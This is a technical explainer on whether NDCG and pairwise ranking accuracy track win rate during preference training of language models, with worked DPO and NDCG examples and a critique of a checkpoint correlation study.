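# Do ranking metrics such as NDCG track win rate and pairwise ranking accuracy during preference training?

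## What NDCG, ranking accuracy and win rate each measure

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. People or a second model supply the judgements, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The methods differ, but with all of them the developer has to work out during training whether the model is improving.

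Ranking metrics measure how well a model orders a fixed list of responses of known quality. Two common ones are normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which came to language models from web search, and ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Win rate is the share of a model's newly written responses that a judge prefers to some alternative. It is the usual measure for comparing training methods, but it takes more time and money. If the ranking metrics rose and fell with win rate from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next, a developer could track them instead, and perhaps even train on them. Published results conflict on whether they do, and some of the disagreement may come from exactly what each metric counts.

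### From preferences to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a model already trained on examples of good responses. A frozen copy of that model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A second copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$, continues training. Both assign a probability to any response $y$ given a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given everything before it. The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

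To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about where the preferences come from. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

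A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This makes the strong assumption that all responses to a prompt sit on a single scale, so if A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at nine to one. A group of raters with different tastes may not follow this pattern, and a majority can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

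The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn high reward, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and note that its best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

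Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is very expensive to estimate, because it runs over every possible response. Solving for the reward, however, gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

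$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is one for both responses, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response's ratio rises relative to the rejected response's.

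### Three scores, three orderings

A language model generates text, so using it to rank a list of responses requires choosing how the policy scores each one. The literature uses three different scores.

The simplest is the log-likelihood, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. It favours short responses, since every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. The length-normalised log-likelihood, $\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, divides by the number of tokens to correct for this. The last is the quantity inside the DPO loss, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how far training has moved the response up or down. Researchers often call it the implicit reward. The three can disagree completely, as an invented example shows:

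| Response | Tokens | Log-likelihood, policy | Per token | Log-likelihood, reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −30 | −1.5 | −31 | +1 |
| B | 60 | −72 | −1.2 | −74 | +2 |
| C | 40 | −56 | −1.4 | −60 | +4 |

Raw log-likelihood puts A first, the per-token figure puts B first and the log-ratio puts C first. (The value of $\beta$ makes no difference to the order, as long as it is positive.)

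Researchers disagree about which score to trust most. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue for the per-token score because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. They also found that after DPO training, the per-token ordering matched the implicit-reward ordering in only about half of the training examples. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, are more doubtful about the per-token score, because a model samples from its ordinary probabilities and it is unclear how anyone would sample from length-normalised ones. They report both scores. On one validation set, four well-known preference-trained models ordered 53 to 54% of pairs correctly by the per-token score, slightly better than chance, and 40 to 42% by the raw score, clearly worse than chance.

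At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and all the responses tie. Any ordering measure based on the log-ratio then depends on how the software breaks ties. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) store each list with the best response first, so a sorting routine that leaves tied items in place would give the model a perfect ranking before any preference training. The two likelihood scores instead start with whatever ordering the model learned in earlier training.

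### NDCG, and why 0.9 may be a poor score

NDCG compares the model's ordering with fixed quality labels. Each response $j$ has a label $s_j$, which earns it a gain of $2^{s_j} - 1$, and a rank $q_j$ according to the model's score, which discounts that gain by $1/\log_2(1+q_j)$. Adding up the discounted gains gives the DCG, and dividing by the DCG of the ideal order gives a number that equals 1 when the model ranks perfectly:

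$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad \text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{2^{s_j}-1}{\log_2(1+q_j)}$$

A variant, NDCG@k, counts only the top $k$ positions. As *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) points out, NDCG depends only on the order the scores produce, so a model that scores one response barely above another gets the same credit as a model that scores it far above.

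*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) includes a list of eight responses to a prompt about learning magic card tricks, which serves here as a worked example. The best response suggests instructional videos, books and practice on friends. The worst calls it a tough question and replies with another question. The sum for the ideal order is as follows.

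| Rank | Label | Gain | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.569 | 0.631 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.474 | 0.431 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.385 | 0.387 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.310 | 0.356 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.197 | 0.333 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.141 | 0.315 | 0.044 |

The last column adds up to a DCG of 1.986. A model that ranks the responses in reverse, from worst to best, gets every pairwise comparison wrong, but its DCG drops only to 1.396, which gives an NDCG of 0.70.

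A random order scores higher than that on average. Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, derive the average DCG of a shuffled list, which is the mean gain times the sum of the discounts. Here that is 0.424 × 3.953, or 1.677, which gives an average NDCG of 0.84. An NDCG of 0.9 on this list is therefore about a third of the way from the average random score to a perfect one. One of Karmaker and Feng's corrected measures, which subtracts the random score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and the random score, gives 0.36.

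The floor is this high because of how Zhou and colleagues compute the labels. They score each response with a reward model, then set its label to the average Bradley-Terry probability that it beats the responses on its list, including itself. The labels on a list must therefore average one half, and with eight responses none can fall below 1/16, so even the worst response contributes some gain when ranked first. Spreading the rewards out lowers the floor only a little. If the gaps were so wide that every comparison was certain, a random order would still have an average NDCG of about 0.80.

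Web search, where NDCG first became common, is quite different. One of the datasets that Karmaker and Feng use labels documents from 0 to 4, so gains run from 0 to 15, and a query has about 119 documents on average. The eight ranking methods they tried had NDCG scores between 0.15 and 0.44 on the top five positions. A randomly shuffled preference list can score higher than that, so someone used to web search figures could easily mistake its score for a good result.

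How much the missing baseline matters depends on the data. Karmaker and Feng ran 140 significance tests between pairs of ranking methods, using plain NDCG and then the corrected version. Over all queries in the larger dataset, the two versions always agreed about which differences were significant. On the thousand queries where the methods improved least on random ordering, the two versions disagreed in 46 tests. Preference lists probably resemble those thousand queries more than the full set, because many trained models are close to chance at ordering pairs. For a single list, the baseline depends only on the labels and so stays the same throughout training, which means it affects how big an improvement looks but not its direction.

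### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy dispenses with gains and discounts. For each labelled pair it asks whether the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one, and it reports the share of pairs that pass:

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \Pr\big[\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Pairwise ranking accuracy on a list of eight covers 28 pairs. It is 0% for the reversed order, 50% on average for a random order and 100% for the ideal order. It weights a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, so it doesn't necessarily move with NDCG. Some papers use a stricter version for lists. For a dataset with four responses per prompt, Chen and colleagues count a list as correct only if the model gets the whole order right, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time (1 in 24). A score of 30% would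 therefore be well above chance on this measure, but below chance on the pairwise one.

Reward accuracy is the same share computed with rewards instead of likelihoods. The reward is the log-ratio score for a DPO model and the model's own output for a reward model. Reward accuracy is easy to confuse with ranking accuracy, and training logs often show it under a similar name, but the two can differ on the same pair. Suppose raters preferred C to A in the invented example above. Training has raised C by 4 and A by only 1, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But A is still far more likely than C under the policy, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy. The DPO loss directly encourages reward accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio.

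### Win rate, and the choices inside it

To measure win rate, one gives the current policy a set of prompts, has it write a response $y$ to each, and sets that response beside a comparison response $y'$. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers $y$:

$$\text{win rate} = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y'\big]$$

The definition of win rate doesn't specify the judge or the comparison response, and both affect the result a great deal. Evaluations usually compare the policy's response with either the response the dataset marks as chosen or one written by the reference model. Win rate against the reference model starts at about 50%, because the policy begins training as a copy of that model. If the comparison is with the chosen response, the starting point is the reference model's own win rate against it.

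The judge may be a person, a large language model told to pick the better response, or a reward model. Zhou and colleagues report win rates for several combinations of judge and opponent, and the results for a single model can vary widely. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Against the dataset's chosen responses, it won 48% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge and 58% with a reward model as the judge. Against the reference model's responses, it won 76% of the time with the reward model as the judge. One could therefore describe the same model as slightly worse than its training data or as a large improvement, depending on which win rate one cites.

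Win rate also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from their DPO model with those from a model trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the prompt asked simply which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other (67% against 65%).

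### Whose responses, and at what cost

NDCG and both accuracies are off-policy measures when computed this way, because they use responses the current policy did not write. In Zhou and colleagues' lists for the dialogue data, six of the eight responses come from a model with four billion parameters and two from the original dataset, while the policies being trained have 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. Win rate is on-policy. It is measured on the policy's current responses, so it also depends on things that don't affect the ranking of a fixed list, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Rafailov and colleagues' summariser won 36% of comparisons on news articles at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, with the same weights and therefore the same ranking of any fixed list.

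The two kinds of measure differ more than it may seem, because the policy would almost never produce the responses on the list. A log-likelihood of −30, as for response A above, corresponds to about one sample in ten trillion. Responses A and C are both extremely rare under the policy, so their ranking puts little constraint on the text that the policy does produce. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a model could classify the preference data very well, with high ranking accuracy, and still write poor text. It is reasonable to hope that a model that has learned to tell good responses from bad ones will also write better ones, but that is an empirical claim that the definitions do not guarantee.

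It would be useful if ranking metrics tracked win rate, because they take little compute. Scoring a stored response takes one pass through the model, which handles all the tokens in parallel, and the reference model's scores need computing only once. Sorting eight scores afterwards takes almost no time. Zhou and colleagues timed various training losses on lists of up to eight responses with their smallest model, and the losses averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 seconds.

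To measure win rate, the policy must generate responses one token at a time, and a person or a model must then judge them. A reward model needs little compute to do this, so generation takes most of the compute. A language-model judge adds a call to a large model for every prompt, and a small set of prompts gives a noisy estimate. With 500 prompts, the number Chen and colleagues used, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is a little over two percentage points. Human judgement, which Chen and colleagues call the gold standard, costs the most and has biases that depend on who the raters are. Rafailov and colleagues had so few raters that they could collect repeat judgements for only two of their three comparisons.

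AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Measuring win rate at twenty checkpoints would require 16,100 new responses and 16,100 verdicts, whereas NDCG could be computed at all twenty from the same stored lists.

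## How far NDCG and pairwise ranking accuracy can differ

NDCG and pairwise ranking accuracy, when computed from the same score, both depend only on how that score orders the responses. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, while the weight NDCG gives a mistake depends on where it falls in the ranking and how far apart the two responses' labels are.

### Two responses per prompt

A list of two has only two possible orders, so NDCG can take only two values. It is 1 when the preferred response comes first. When the rejected response comes first, NDCG falls short of 1 by

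$$1-\text{NDCG} = \frac{0.369\,(g_w-g_l)}{g_w+0.631\,g_l}$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gains of the preferred and rejected responses, 0.631 is the discount at rank 2, and 0.369 is the difference between the discounts at ranks 1 and 2. Averaged over a dataset, NDCG is therefore one minus a weighted error rate, in which a pair's weight grows with the gap between its labels.

If every pair has the same two labels, such as 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, the weights are all equal and average NDCG is exactly 0.631 + 0.369 × accuracy. A plot of one against the other across checkpoints would then be a straight line, whatever the model had learned.

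NDCG and pairwise accuracy track each other slightly less closely when the gap between labels varies from pair to pair. With labels from the card-trick list above, misordering a pair labelled 0.84 and 0.65 lowers its NDCG by 0.07, while misordering a pair labelled 0.84 and 0.19 lowers it by 0.27. A checkpoint that corrected three pairs with the smaller gap and misordered one with the larger gap would have higher accuracy but lower NDCG than the checkpoint before it.

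### Pairwise accuracy is Kendall's tau on another scale

Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has long compared rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, $C$, subtracts the number they order differently, $D$, and divides by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

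The second equality holds when there are no ties, because $C$ and $D$ then add up to the total number of pairs. Accuracies of 0, 50 and 100% correspond to a tau of −1, 0 and 1. Because tau is a linear function of pairwise accuracy, anything that correlates with tau across a set of models correlates equally well with pairwise accuracy on the same lists.

The main complaint about tau also applies to pairwise ranking accuracy. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) observed that people who work on search usually care more about errors among the high-ranking items, while tau counts errors the same at every rank. *RankDCG* (2018) similarly objects that tau gives no emphasis to rare items of high rank.

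Some evidence on which kind of metric better predicts a practical outcome comes from neural architecture search, where a model that takes little compute to run ranks candidate network designs so that engineers need to train only the most promising ones. *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures via Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain* (2021) compared the metrics of various rankers with the test accuracy of their top ten designs. NDCG had a correlation of up to about 0.8 with that accuracy, higher than tau's. But that outcome depends only on the top of the list, which favours a top-weighted metric. A language model being trained on preferences doesn't pick its answer from the list, so NDCG may not have the same advantage in predicting win rate.

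### Mistakes in a list of eight

The card-trick list shows how much NDCG and pairwise ranking accuracy can differ. Each row of this table gives one ordering the model could produce, with the metrics computed from the labels and discounts given earlier.

| Model's order | Pairs correct (of 28) | Tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 28 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Bottom two swapped | 27 | 0.93 | 0.9995 |
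| Second and third swapped | 27 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| Top two swapped | 27 | 0.93 | 0.959 |
| Bottom four reversed | 22 | 0.57 | 0.990 |
| Best last, the rest in order | 21 | 0.50 | 0.902 |
| Best first, the rest reversed | 7 | −0.50 | 0.898 |
| Fully reversed | 0 | −1.00 | 0.703 |

Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG about eighty times as much as swapping the bottom two, although each swap misorders exactly one pair. Much of this difference comes from position, but the labels matter too. The second and third responses have labels of 0.65 and 0.61, so swapping them lowers NDCG only a fifteenth as much as swapping the top two. This small penalty seems right, since such close reward model scores hardly indicate a preference. But NDCG also depends heavily on the label of the best response, and if the reward model has overrated that response, the error affects NDCG more than any other labelling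 error would.

One order can also have higher NDCG than another but lower pairwise accuracy. Reversing the bottom four responses puts six pairs in the wrong order, yet NDCG is higher than after the single swap at the top. Two orders can also have nearly the same NDCG but opposite values of tau. Putting the best response first and reversing the rest gets 25% of pairs right, while putting it last and keeping the rest in order gets 75% right. NDCG is about 0.90 in both cases, above the average of 0.84 for a random order, so a model could be far worse than chance at ordering pairs and still score better than chance on NDCG.

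AP correlation, a rank correlation that Yilmaz and colleagues proposed to emphasise the top of the ranking, disagrees with NDCG here. It is the probability that a random item below first place and a random item above it are in the right order, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is −0.26 with the best response first and the rest reversed, and 0.71 with the best response last and the rest in the right order. Weighting by position is therefore not enough to produce NDCG's near-tie between the two rankings. NDCG also takes into account that the best response is much better than the others, which no statistic based on ranks alone can do.

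Across all 40,320 possible orders of these eight responses, the correlation between NDCG and pairwise accuracy is 0.83. This is fairly high, but it still allows disagreements like those in the table.

### Gains, discounts and cut-offs

Some of NDCG's behaviour comes from choices that its users rarely revisit, such as the gain of $2^s-1$. With web-search grades from 0 to 4, this formula gives a grade-4 document 15 times the gain of a grade-1 document, compared with 4 times if the grades were used as gains directly. With labels between 0 and 1, the formula changes little. The best card-trick response has 5.6 times the gain of the worst, compared with 4.4 times if the labels were used directly.

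The discount matters more. The next table recomputes NDCG for the two orders that nearly tied, using the usual logarithmic discount and three others. Zhou and colleagues also tried all four in a training loss.

| Discount at rank $r$ | Best first, the rest reversed | Best last, the rest in order |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{r}$ | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| $1/\log_2(1+r)$ | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| $1/r$ | 0.846 | 0.843 |
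| $1/r^2$ | 0.871 | 0.771 |

Accuracy is higher for the order with the best response last. NDCG is also higher for that order with the two gentler discounts, but it is lower with the two steeper ones, and at $1/r^2$ the difference is large.

The right discount depends on what the metric is for. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* attributes the discount to search engine users being less likely to look at a document the further down it appears. A chatbot user normally sees one response rather than a list, so that reason doesn't apply. Zhou and colleagues argue that emphasis on the top still suits human preferences, because preference rankings also give priority to the better responses. Their argument supports some discount but doesn't establish how steep it should be.

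Researchers in information retrieval have studied the choice of gain and discount functions empirically. Kanoulas and Aslam (2009), in *Empirical justification of the gain and discount function for nDCG*, derived the functions from data, looking for those that made the metric most efficient or most stable. Urbano and Marrero (2015), in *How do Gain and Discount Functions Affect the Correlation between DCG and User Satisfaction?*, ran a large user study to relate DCG to user satisfaction. A developer who wants NDCG to predict win rate could similarly test different discounts on past training runs and choose the one that predicts it best.

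NDCG with a cutoff, written NDCG@k, gives no weight to positions after k. NDCG@1 therefore depends only on the response that the model ranks first. It is 1 when the best response comes first and 0.72 when the second-best comes first and the best comes last, even though pairwise accuracy can be higher in the latter case. A perfect NDCG@2 requires the best two responses to come first and second. That guarantees the correct order for 13 of the 28 pairs but not for the other 15, so pairwise accuracy can be anywhere from 46% to 100%.

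NDCG and pairwise accuracy also differ on long lists. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* proves that with the logarithmic discount and no cut-off, NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking method as the list grows, even a random one, whose pairwise accuracy stays at 50%. NDCG can still compare methods, because on long enough lists it consistently scores one of two substantially different methods above the other, though the difference keeps shrinking. The paper compared two trained rankers with a random one on 40 search queries with 5,000 documents each. Their NDCG scores were very close but clearly distinct on an enlarged scale. When the discount halved at every rank, the random ranker scored about as well as the trained ones. These results for long lists don't apply directly to preference lists, which have four or eight responses, but they are a reason not to compare NDCG between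 datasets with lists of different lengths.

### Why the averages still rise together

If a model ranks a worse response above a better one and an update swaps them, both NDCG and pairwise ranking accuracy rise. NDCG rises in proportion to the gap in gains times the gap in discounts. Accuracy rises because the swapped pair is now correct and, for each response ranked between the two, the swap either corrects both of that response's pairs with them or leaves the number of correct pairs unchanged. A training run made up only of such swaps therefore raises both metrics at every step. The metrics can move in opposite directions only if the model gets worse at some comparisons while it gets better at others.

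Averaging over many prompts hides most of the disagreement on individual lists. For example, a model might be tested on 500 lists with the card-trick labels at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. At the first checkpoint it orders every list at random, and by the last it orders 20% of them perfectly and the rest still at random. Average accuracy then rises from 50% to 60% and average NDCG from 0.844 to 0.875. Random variation in each average is small compared with these rises (well under one percentage point for accuracy), so the correlation across the ten checkpoints should be about 0.99. Zhou and colleagues report similar correlations in their runs. Correlations this high can occur even if the metrics are no more closely related than the 0.83 above, provided that the model gets steadily better at ordering.

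What the model learns first affects how much each metric moves. A model that learns only to put the best response first, and orders the other seven at random, has an average accuracy of 62.5% and an average NDCG of 0.951. A model that learns only to put the worst response last has the same average accuracy, but its average NDCG is 0.873. Measured by NDCG, the first model has made more than three times as much progress.

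Training could also raise one metric while lowering the other. Suppose the model that puts the best response first loses that ability but learns to put the three worst responses last in the right order, leaving the other five in random order. Pairwise accuracy rises to 82% while NDCG drops to 0.926. Something like this might happen when training pushes bad responses down without separating the good ones, and a developer who tracked only one metric wouldn't see the other move in the opposite direction.

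### Ties

The simple formula linking accuracy to tau fails when pairs are tied. Chen and colleagues define reward accuracy with a strict inequality, so it is 0% at the start of preference training, when all the log-ratios tie. The formula then gives a tau of −1, a perfect reversal, but the definition of tau gives 0 because no pair is in the right or the wrong order. A tie-corrected version of tau, used in *Extreme Algorithm Selection With Dyadic Feature Representation* (2020), gives zero divided by zero. *The treatment of ties in AP correlation* (2017) warns that different ways of handling ties can lead to very different scores.

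NDCG ignores the order of two responses with equal labels, since they earn the same gain, but pairwise accuracy needs a rule for such ties. Chen and colleagues either leave tied pairs out or count a tied pair as correct if the model gives the two responses probabilities within 0.01 of each other. Whole responses usually have probabilities far below 0.01, so taken literally, the second rule counts almost every tied pair as correct on the raw score, whatever the model has learned. The rule is informative only for the length-normalised score.

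### Exact-match accuracy

For lists, Chen and colleagues use exact-match accuracy, which counts a list as correct only if the whole order is right. It can differ from pairwise accuracy even more than NDCG does. A list of four responses has six pairs, so a model that swapped one neighbouring pair in every list would have a pairwise accuracy of 83% and an exact-match accuracy of zero. With eight responses, a random order would be correct only one time in 40,320, so the measure is of little use on longer lists.

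Chen and colleagues applied it to UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt and quality scores from GPT-4. The fourteen models they tested matched the whole order on 1.2 to 3.5% of lists, all below the 4.2% expected by chance. For the raw likelihood, length probably explains part of this, because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their likelihood. The results for per-token scores are also below chance, at 2.1 to 3.5%, which is harder to explain. Tied quality scores may be part of the reason if lists containing them stayed in the sample, because tied responses have no strict order to match.

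Percentages this low are also too coarse to track a training run. By the per-token score, the Zephyr model matched 2.7% of lists before DPO and 3.5% after, a difference of eight lists in a sample of 1,000.

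## The view that NDCG tracks win rate during training

Zhou and colleagues make the most direct case that NDCG rises and falls with win rate. They argue that NDCG would reduce a mismatch between how researchers train and evaluate language models, and support this with measurements from checkpoints of two training runs.

### The mismatch between losses and win rate

Researchers usually compare preference-trained models by win rate, but the losses they train with measure something else. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall just because the model has widened the gap on pairs it already ordered correctly. Suppose a dataset has two correctly ordered pairs, with gaps of 1 and 0.1, and an average loss of 0.48. If an update changes the gaps to 4 and −0.2, the second pair is now in the wrong order and reward accuracy has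 halved, yet the average loss falls to 0.41. Since the loss can improve while the model gets worse at ordering its own training pairs, there is little reason to trust it as a guide to win rate, which depends on text the model has yet to write.

Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that lowering current losses may not raise win rates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give win rate an even more central place in *Preference learning made easy*, where they prove that only a form of win rate respects both the preferences in the data and how common the responses are.

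Zhao and colleagues had a similar motive in 2024, when they asked whether ranking metrics could serve as training objectives for language models. Their revised version, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, adds an argument about lists. With a single pair, the DPO loss is at most log 2 (about 0.69) exactly when the order is right. With three or more responses, an average loss below log 2 does not guarantee the right order. For example, if the best, middle and worst responses have implicit rewards of 3, 0 and 0.5, the loss averaged over the three pairs is only 0.37, even though the middle and worst responses are in the wrong order. NDCG over the whole list reaches 1 only when the order agrees with the labels.

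The point about the log 2 threshold is fair, but a low DPO loss can still be informative. One misordered pair adds at least log 2 to the total loss, so with three pairs, an average loss below 0.23 guarantees that all three are ordered correctly.

The proposed remedy comes from web search, where researchers have successfully trained ranking models directly on smooth approximations of the evaluation metric. That metric is often NDCG, so training on it removes the mismatch. For language models the evaluation metric is win rate, so training on NDCG removes the mismatch only to the extent that NDCG tracks win rate.

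### Why NDCG might be a good stand-in

Zhou and colleagues' main reason is that emphasis on the top of the list suits human preferences. They support this with a 2016 meta-analysis of how people attend to positive emotional stimuli, which is rather indirect evidence about chatbot responses.

Their labels suggest a better argument. Each is an average probability of beating a response from the same list, so it is already a kind of reward-model win rate. Imagine a policy that can write only the eight responses on the list, and writes response $j$ with probability $p_j$. Its win rate against a random response from the list is

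$$\text{win rate against the list} = \sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j\, s_j$$

DCG is almost the same sum, because the gain $2^{s}-1$ is nearly linear in $s$ over the range of these labels and the discount takes the place of $p_j$. So DCG rises and falls with the win rate of a policy that writes each response with probability proportional to the discount at the rank it gives that response. On the card-trick list, such a policy would win 57% of the time with the ideal order and 42% with the reverse order.

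A real policy restricted to the list would probably put much more of its probability on one response. The log-likelihoods of whole responses often differ by ten or more, which makes the most likely response thousands of times as probable as the next. The policy would then nearly always produce that response, and its win rate would be close to the response's label.

This favours top-weighted metrics over pairwise accuracy. Two orders of the card-trick list nearly tied on NDCG, one with the best response first and the rest reversed, and one with the best response last and the rest in order. Pairwise accuracy is much higher for the second. But a policy that always wrote its first choice would win 84% of the time with the first order and 65% with the second, so the order with the higher accuracy has the lower win rate. NDCG's near-tie is closer to the truth, though it also suggests that the usual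 discount reduces the weight of lower ranks too little for such a policy, and that NDCG@1 might do better.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes the policy chooses a response from the list, whereas a real policy writes new text. The argument also assumes that the responses are ranked by raw likelihood, because the model samples from that likelihood. One has to measure whether NDCG still tracks win rate without these assumptions.

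### The checkpoint study

Zhou and colleagues measured it with two models from Alibaba's open Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, with about 161,000 training pairs and 8,500 test pairs, expanded into the lists of eight described earlier. A larger Qwen1.5 model generated the extra responses at temperature 0.7, and a reward model built on DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model, scored each list.

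They then trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the training data) with their own loss, a smooth approximation of NDCG. At checkpoints during training, they measured NDCG, ranking accuracy and reward-model win rate. The Pearson correlations across checkpoints, which would be 1 if the points lay exactly on a rising straight line, were as follows.

| Metrics compared | 0.5B model | 1.8B model |
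|---|---|---|
| NDCG and reward-model win rate | 0.952 | 0.844 |
| Ranking accuracy and reward-model win rate | 0.949 | 0.807 |
| NDCG and ranking accuracy | 0.994 | 0.977 |

All six are high. In the smaller model's run, a linear fit to NDCG explains 91% of the variation in win rate, so a developer who watched only NDCG would have had a good idea of how win rate was changing. In the larger model's run the figure is 71%, which is still useful but leaves much more room for a checkpoint with higher NDCG to have a lower win rate.

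Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the correlation is weaker for the larger model. The win rates may be noisy, or the relationship may be nonlinear, for instance because win rate levels off while NDCG is still rising. Nonlinearity would lower a Pearson correlation even if the two metrics never moved in opposite directions, but it would matter less to someone who only wants to choose the best checkpoint.

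### What Zhou and colleagues infer

They conclude that optimising NDCG can improve both win rate and ranking accuracy, and that NDCG correlates more strongly with human preference win rates than the optimisation targets of existing methods do.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The only other metric they correlate with win rate is ranking accuracy, and NDCG's advantage over it is 0.003 in one run and 0.037 in the other. A large advantage was hardly possible for the smaller model, because NDCG and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.994). Given that and the 0.952 correlation between NDCG and win rate, the correlation between accuracy and win rate must lie between 0.91 and 0.98. For the larger model the possible range is wider, from 0.71 to 0.94, and the observed 0.807 is near the middle.

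Existing methods also don't optimise ranking accuracy. DPO minimises a loss that can fall while pairs become misordered, as the example with two pairs showed. To compare NDCG with existing targets, one would compute the DPO loss and the losses of other methods at the same checkpoints and correlate each with win rate. This comparison would be easy to run and might well favour NDCG, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

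The correlations also don't involve human preferences directly, because the judge was a reward model. It was apparently the same model that labelled the lists, and this overlap alone could raise the correlation.

The first conclusion, that optimising NDCG improves win rate, has better support, because both runs trained on an approximation of NDCG and win rate rose along with NDCG. But nearly any reasonable preference training raises win rate at first, so the correlations alone can't show that NDCG was responsible. The comparison with models trained on other losses is more relevant evidence.

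The choice of loss also makes the study less informative for developers who want to use NDCG only for monitoring, since they would probably train with DPO or reinforcement learning. A model's ordering of responses and its writing may improve at similar rates when it is trained to raise NDCG but not when it is trained another way. There are no correlations from a DPO run for comparison.

### Missing details

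The first version of the paper, which Zhou and colleagues later retitled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, omits several details that affect how to interpret the correlations.

The paper doesn't give the number of checkpoints or their spacing. The p-values for most of the correlations match what eight checkpoints would produce, so eight is a reasonable guess. Spacing matters because a model typically changes fastest at the start of a run, while near the end a developer is choosing between similar models. Checkpoints taken mostly from the start would therefore give different results from checkpoints taken near the end.

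Zhou and colleagues also don't specify whether they computed NDCG and ranking accuracy on lists from the training or the test data. They used test prompts when they compared the rewards of responses from different models, and may have done the same here. On training lists, NDCG would partly measure how well the model had fitted examples it had already seen, so a high correlation would be more impressive on test lists.

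The opponent used to calculate win rate is also unspecified. These models' win rate would start at about 30% against the dataset's chosen responses and about 50% against the reference model's responses. The two versions could therefore follow differently shaped curves over the same run and correlate differently with NDCG.

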